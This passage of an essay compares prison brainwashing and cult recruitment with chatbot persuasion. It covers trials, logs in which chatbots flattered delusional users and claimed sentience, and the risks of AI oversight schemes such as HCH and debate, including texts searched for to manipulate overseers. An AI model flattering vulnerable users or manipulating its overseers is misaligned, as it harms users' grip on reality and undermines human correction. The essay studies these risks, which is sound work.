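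Very rare effects would not show up in the average result of even the largest trial. Suppose one reader in 10,000 moved the full 100 points and nobody else moved. A trial with 77,000 people would include about eight such readers, and they would raise the average by only 0.01 points. Researchers could look for them by reporting how many people moved more than some threshold, such as 50 points. They would have to subtract the share who did so in the control group, since some people misread the question or click carelessly.

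The trials are also unlikely to include the people at greatest risk. Someone having a manic episode probably won't sign up for a paid survey about housing policy. Also, no ethics board would let researchers spend months trying to give people delusions.

### Influence that nobody intended

In all these trials, someone told the AI to persuade, but ordinary chatbots can also influence people without such an instruction. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports a trial of spoken conversations in which people's opinions shifted even when nobody had told the AI to change them.

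In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday requests for information and advice and found persuasive techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of human comments on the same topics. However, they counted logical argument as a technique, so almost any helpful explanation would qualify. They also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

In a longer trial, researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, or about two hours and 20 minutes in total. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the conversations changed their preferences about turning to AI for emotional support, even though the researchers had assigned them to have these conversations. The change was modest, but it concerns whom people confide in, which mattered a great deal in the prisons and the workshops.

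### Nineteen people's chat logs

The most extreme reported changes come from conversations far longer than any trial. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026) collected the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some people had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

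About half of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, attached grand importance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

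The percentages are approximate because an AI classified most of these messages, and in a test sample it agreed with the researchers' majority judgement 78% of the time. They also can't show how common such cases are, because many participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions.

Conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. Those messages may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have written more and expressed more affection.

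*DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people to test more recent chatbots and found that the chatbots still produced the kinds of replies seen in these cases. It did not test how these replies affected users.

### How common such cases are

Three organisations' data give rates for larger groups, but each measures something different.

| What was counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Users active in a given week |
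| Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | 1.5 million conversations |
| Conversations in which such distortion seemed to have happened (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% | 1.5 million conversations |
| Patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them (Danish records) | 0.07% (38 people) | About 54,000 psychiatric patients |

The first estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, notes that the company had recently reported 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. But OpenAI warned that its system also flags people who are not ill. In an invented example, 100 out of a million users are psychotic or manic. A system that detects 90 of them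 and wrongly flags just 0.06% of everyone else will flag about 690 people, or 0.07% of users, and only 13% of those flagged will be ill. OpenAI did not publish the error rate needed to correct its estimate. Many of the people it correctly flagged would have been ill even without ChatGPT.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They report rates per conversation, which we can't convert into rates per person. The 19 people in the chat-log study averaged about 250 conversations each, so one badly affected person could add hundreds of conversations to a count. Sharma and colleagues also found that some users adopted conspiracy theories endorsed by Claude and then acted on them.

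The Danish figure comes from *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, a study of psychiatric records. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the researchers found mentions of chatbots in the notes of 126 patients and judged that 38 of them might have been harmed, 11 of those through worsened delusions. The total of 54,000 patients is from the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The true number of harmed patients could be much higher, because doctors who never asked about chatbots would have had no chatbot use to record.

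Three of these figures are close to 0.07%, which is a coincidence. Nobody knows how often chatbots make healthy people delusional, and none of the three measures it.

### Prior illness and cause

A person who is becoming manic may sleep little, write for hours and develop grand theories. Their chat log would then show delusions growing alongside heavy chatbot use even if the chatbot had no effect. The chatbot could instead have worsened an existing illness, or started one that would not otherwise have occurred.

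Individual cases rarely show whether a chatbot caused a person's delusions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attributed the episode itself to drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she developed delusions of grandeur. But when she reached hospital she also had a fever, cold symptoms and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors investigated physical causes too.

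*The Parallel Consultation*, a review, concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. But Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the Danish study, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Both positions are reasonable, because a doctor can advise caution before anyone has proved the cause.

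Companies could provide better evidence when they replace a flattering model with a more careful one. If they gave the new model to a random half of users first, researchers could compare how many people in each half later needed psychiatric care. The researchers would need very large groups and users' consent to access their medical records.

Courts may reach decisions sooner. Moore and colleagues note in their study of the chat logs that two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Shortly before the suits, OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. A court could hold the company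 responsible for harm to particular users without deciding how often chatbots cause delusions.

### Exposure, control and results

The chat logs are closer than the trials to the earlier cases in hours of exposure. The 19 people's logs averaged about 20,600 messages each. If each message and its reply together took a minute, that would be roughly 170 hours, more than 700 times as long as a 14-minute trial.

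| Setting | Hours of exposure | Control over company and information | Share greatly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prisons | Over 10,000 for Dr. Vincent | Near-total | 1 lasting convert among Lifton's 25 Westerners |
| London workshops | About 30 waking hours in a weekend | Near-complete, but guests could leave | 8–10% joined; about 4% were members after two years |
| Persuasion trials | Up to about a quarter of an hour | None | Not reported |
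| Logs of delusional conversations | Roughly 170 on average | None imposed | Unknown, because the study selected people who were harmed |

The hours are rough estimates. The last column compares different kinds of change, such as joining a church, developing a delusion and moving 10 points on a question about taxes.

Nobody forced the chatbot users to keep reading or kept them away from their friends, but some may have isolated themselves by spending so many hours talking to something that nearly always agreed with them. This is much weaker control than in Peking, where the authorities arranged for a prisoner to hear the same view from everyone in his cell. Still, a chatbot user can hear their own view repeated at any hour and has to decide to ask someone else, which may matter to a person who is lonely or already losing touch with reality.

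The Chinese interrogators wanted Communists and the Unification Church wanted followers of Moon, but no one had chosen the beliefs that the chatbots in the logs encouraged. The theories about faster-than-light travel seem to have grown out of users' own ideas, which the chatbots praised and elaborated. Even if the conversations caused these delusions, that would not show that a writer could choose a belief in advance and bring a particular reader to hold it.

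## What failed conversion under near-total control implies for text

The prison cases support an indirect argument that a writer could rarely convert a reader through text alone:

1. The captors could use every channel of influence, including text.
2. They converted few people.
3. Text alone is weaker than text combined with everything else the captors had.
4. So text alone will convert few people.

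The claim that the captors converted few people is the best supported. Only one of the 25 Westerners in Lifton's study was a lasting convert, and none of about 118 airmen came to fully believe his own false confession. But few men got the full treatment, too few to rule out that an all-out effort could still have converted one in ten or more. Compliance was far more common than conversion. Between a third and a half of the airmen pressed to confess to germ warfare signed a confession.

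The captors had every channel available to them but used some badly. Dr. Vincent was exposed to plenty of text, since his cellmates read Communist texts aloud and argued about them for ten hours a day or more. But the lecturers on the Yalu told American prisoners that very few Americans owned cars. The captors mostly used standard Party material, and there is no sign that they looked for what would work best on a given American soldier.

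A reader with no reason to distrust a text may be easier to persuade than a prisoner. Captors can hand a prisoner any letter that a writer outside the prison could send, so they should do at least as well as the writer, but only if the rest of the treatment doesn't spoil the letter's effect. Biderman found that attempts to get a false confession were especially likely to fail when interrogators beat the man. The missionary whom soldiers arrested over his staplers could never take Communists seriously again, and would probably have laughed at a pamphlet that he might have read with interest at home.

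The argument still gives good reason to doubt that an ordinary propagandist could write something that converts most of its readers. It is weaker evidence against what *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls super-persuasion, the ability to convince most people of any viewpoint in a single conversation. According to the paper, future AI systems might develop this ability, either because developers train them to persuade or as a by-product of other skills. Super-persuasion is close to Edward Hunter's strong claim about brainwashing, but it doesn't require imprisonment. The captors failed despite having far more time and power than a writer has, which makes it less likely that a machine could succeed but doesn't rule it out.

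An overseer could go wrong without anything like super-persuasion, though.

### HCH and misleading questions

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it as a way to define what a person would conclude if they had far more time to think than anyone has. A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. For example, someone who wants to know whether a certain event helped cause the Great Depression might ask a copy when the event happened. If each copy asks ten questions and the tree has four levels, there are 1,000 copies at the bottom and 1,111 people altogether. Nobody can copy people, so developers would train an AI to imitate the person, and the imitation would probably inherit the person's weaknesses.

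In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are talking to. His example is a clever argument that convinces one copy to sabotage the group's work. An outsider might plant the argument in the original question, or the copies might come across it in their own research. The affected copy then sends its answer up the tree, where it could mislead the next reader.

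An honest overseer can also get the answer wrong. If developers train an AI on that answer, the error can do damage similar to that of an attack, though it is not an attack in Christiano's sense.

### One programme and many people, or one person and many texts

The prison figures show how one programme worked on many people, but to judge whether an overseer is safe, we need to know how many different texts would work on one person. A programme can fail on nearly everyone even if nearly everyone is vulnerable to some other form of influence.

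Suppose 1,000 people each read the same 1,000 texts, and each text misleads exactly five readers. A researcher who tested any one text would find that it fails on 99.5% of people, and might call it harmless. But together the texts mislead readers 5,000 times, an average of five times per reader. If these cases are scattered at random, about 993 of the 1,000 readers are misled at least once, but if the same five people are misled every time, the other 995 are never misled.

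We can't tell from the history whether only a few people can be converted or whether different people need different approaches, because no prison tried 1,000 different approaches on one person. Schein thought that prison could change only people who were already predisposed to change, which suggests that a few people account for most of the successes. But Jane Darrow's captors reached her through her guilt about living as a privileged foreigner in China, and someone without that guilt might have had a different weak point that nobody looked for.

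Choosing a careful person as overseer will remove most of the risk if only a few people are vulnerable to nearly everything, but it will help much less if nearly everyone has a few weak points of their own. Even if failures are rare, a single one can be disastrous, as the deaths at Jonestown showed.

### How many texts a machine could try

If an interrogator had tried a new argument on Vincent every hour, ten hours a day, for three and a half years, he would have used about 13,000. If one argument in a million would have worked, he would have had about a 1.3% chance of finding one, while a machine that tried ten million would have found ten on average.

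The rate of one in a million is invented. If no such text exists, a longer search won't find one. It would be a little surprising if none existed, since human evolution didn't prepare the brain to withstand every possible piece of writing.

But the comparison overstates what the machine can do. It can write ten million texts, but at 30 seconds each the overseer would need about 40 years of full-time work to read them. The machine therefore has to predict which ones will work, and its predictions may be wrong. Interrogators also had the advantage of adapting to each man over months and improving with practice, which a count of arguments leaves out. A machine can adapt too, although information about the reader added very little in the persuasion trials.

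Christiano tried to guess how rare successful attacks are. He imagined picking questions at random, roughly as a well-meaning person might, and showing them to a thoughtful researcher who knew about the dangers. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ (100 million) such questions would not include an attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear.

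These are only intuitions, but people could test the lower figure. Christiano estimated that ten people could produce about two million questions a year, and that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as choosing questions at random. At those rates, the ten people would need roughly three weeks to five years to match 100 million random questions.

If they found no attacks, the rule of three would put the rate below about 3 in 100 million. A tree of a billion similar questions could still contain up to 30 attacks. The test would also be weak evidence about texts that a capable machine had searched for, because those are not a random sample.

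### One wrong answer

An attacker can succeed without converting the overseer. If the overseer is choosing between two answers from an AI, one wrong choice rewards the AI for the wrong thing, even if the overseer's values haven't changed. This is closer to compliance or ordinary error than to conversion, so low conversion rates are not very reassuring.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the style of an argument affects such choices. The study used debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The systems argued over who was guilty in detective puzzles with known solutions. The researchers had an AI rewrite one side's arguments, for instance to use more jargon or more words, without changing the facts of the story. Each of 369 people read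 one debate and chose a culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), or about one reader in twelve, even though readers earned a bonus for getting the answer right. Not all of these changes were errors, because the researchers applied the same styles to both the true and the false side. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure may be too high for these styles in general. It may be more realistic for an attacker, who would also keep whatever seemed to work.

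Debate can still improve people's judgments overall. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead.

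Even after the debate, more than 40% of the judges were wrong. The questions were hard, and the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so a trained overseer would probably do better. But readers can make many mistakes without anyone converting them.

However, a mistake is easier to repair than a conversion. An honest overseer who got something wrong would want to know, and a colleague could check the work, but an overseer who had changed sides might hide the mistake.

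### Reading with no other source of information

A copy in HCH may see nothing but text, both in the question it receives and in the answers to anything it asks. Vincent eventually reached Hong Kong, where he could see a new French steamer for himself, and the smokers at Barrytown could slip outside and compare their doubts. A copy can't do either unless its designers give it an independent source of information or someone to talk to. Control over what it learns could therefore be more complete than in the Peking cells.

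But an attacker would not normally have that control. In Peking, the same authorities ran the cells, the study sessions and the interrogations, whereas an attacker on HCH might write only a small part of what a copy reads, since much of it comes from the designers and the other copies. HCH would resemble the prison much more closely if other copies had already gone wrong and were sending back misleading answers.

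A copy would also be much better off than a prisoner in other ways. It would not be hungry or exhausted, or depend on the attacker for food, company or safety. The debility, dependency and dread that Farber and colleagues used to explain the airmen's confessions would be largely absent. A copy could refuse to answer a question that looked like an attempt to manipulate it. Its designers could restart it after each question, so nobody could wear it down over months.

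These protections have drawbacks. An overseer who refuses every suspicious question will also refuse some honest ones, and refusing everything would be safe but useless. Restarting can even help an attacker. A prisoner who caught his interrogator lying could distrust him from then on, but a fresh copy would not remember the last attempt, so an attacker could keep trying different texts on the same person in the same state of mind. The designers could reduce this advantage by keeping a record of suspicious questions and showing it to each new copy.

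### How failures add up

Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of going wrong on a question. If 1,000 readers answer one question each and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99%. If a single bad answer can spoil the final result, a large tree is almost certain to fail even though each reader's risk is small.

Voting can greatly reduce this risk. Take less reliable readers, who go wrong 4% of the time, and have five of them answer each yes-or-no question. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five fail:

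10 × 0.04³ × 0.96² + 5 × 0.04⁴ × 0.96 + 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.0006

The majority fails about 0.06% of the time, compared with 4% for one reader. With the more reliable readers, who fail 0.5% of the time, a majority of five would fail about once in 800,000 questions. A tree of 1,000 questions would then have a 0.12% chance of containing a wrong majority. Without voting, it would have a 99% chance of at least one failure.

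These calculations require independence. If one reader fails on a question, that must not make the others any more likely to fail on it.

### Why copies fail together

HCH consists of copies of one person, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Christiano separates failures that happen by chance from failures that a particular situation reliably causes. He imagines that he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million. Other copies would probably not feel it on the same day, so they could outvote him. But if a clever argument turns one copy into a saboteur, it will do the same to every other copy that sees it.

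All the readers in this table go wrong 4% of the time, but for different reasons:

| Why the readers fail | One reader | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, such as a lapse of attention | 4% | 0.06% |
| 3% of questions mislead every copy, and the other failures are chance | 4% | 3% |
| 4% of questions mislead every copy, and there are no chance failures | 4% | 4% |

Adding more copies makes no difference when every failure comes from the question. When the causes are mixed, voting removes nearly all the chance failures but leaves the ones an attacker could use.

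Using copies of one person does not protect a large tree either, because the copies read different questions. If 0.5% of questions mislead this person, and the tree asks 1,000 questions chosen independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one is misleading. Having five copies answer each question does not change that chance, since a question that misleads one copy would mislead all five.

Panels of AI judges give some idea of how large the problem can be. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees for majority voting assume independent errors, but language models often go wrong on the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven families of AI models on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine disagreed with the majority of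 100 human annotators on 51 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges.

Kohli used a standard formula to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For these nine judges r was about 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a very large panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. If r is 1, as it would be for copies that always fail together, the effective number is 1 however many judges there are.

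Near-copies don't always fail together, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models but far below 1. Several AI systems trained separately to imitate the same person might therefore catch some of one another's mistakes, which exact copies would be less likely to do.

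Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges. When all the judges were copies of one model, increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of seven copies of one model. The researchers had instructed the AI judges to start with true or false beliefs, so the exact percentages would not carry over to normal use.

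The better results from mixed panels suggest using different people instead of copies of one person. Different people would still share many assumptions and intuitions, so their errors would not be completely independent, and the designers would have more people to vet. But a text that exploited one person's particular weak point would no longer be sure to work on the others.

### Splitting questions into simpler ones

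Christiano's main proposal is to break a question into pieces so simple that none of them could contain an attack. Each copy would read only a few pieces, so no copy would have to read a whole dangerous argument. The proposal does not rely on different readers catching one another's mistakes.

To make this more precise, he defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that his random procedure would pick that question. Common questions have low complexity and rare ones have high complexity. Using logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 10⁸ picks has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that comes up once in 10³⁰ has about 100 bits. Splitting a question tends to lower its complexity because the same simple piece can come from many larger questions. People might ask when an event happened while studying its causes, its effects or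 something else entirely.

The proposal works only if the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the pieces the group needs to read. An attacker would then need a question that still did harm after the group had taken it apart. Christiano hoped to repeat the process by building groups out of groups, so that each round made the simplest attack more complex. He also wrote that this definition of complexity could not be right and that he expected a better one.

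Splitting questions makes the group less capable at some tasks. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it worse, and with enough splitting the group might only be able to recommend a French dictionary. Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the group could still learn to make safe use of outside expertise.

A group can also go wrong when every member behaves well. In one of Christiano's examples, one copy describes what the user wants, and another works out which action would best satisfy that description. Each task is reasonable, but together they could lead the group to act on a mistaken description of the user's wishes. Prisoners in the Yalu camps were also drawn into collaboration by steps that seemed trivial, but a prisoner could at least look back over everything he had signed.
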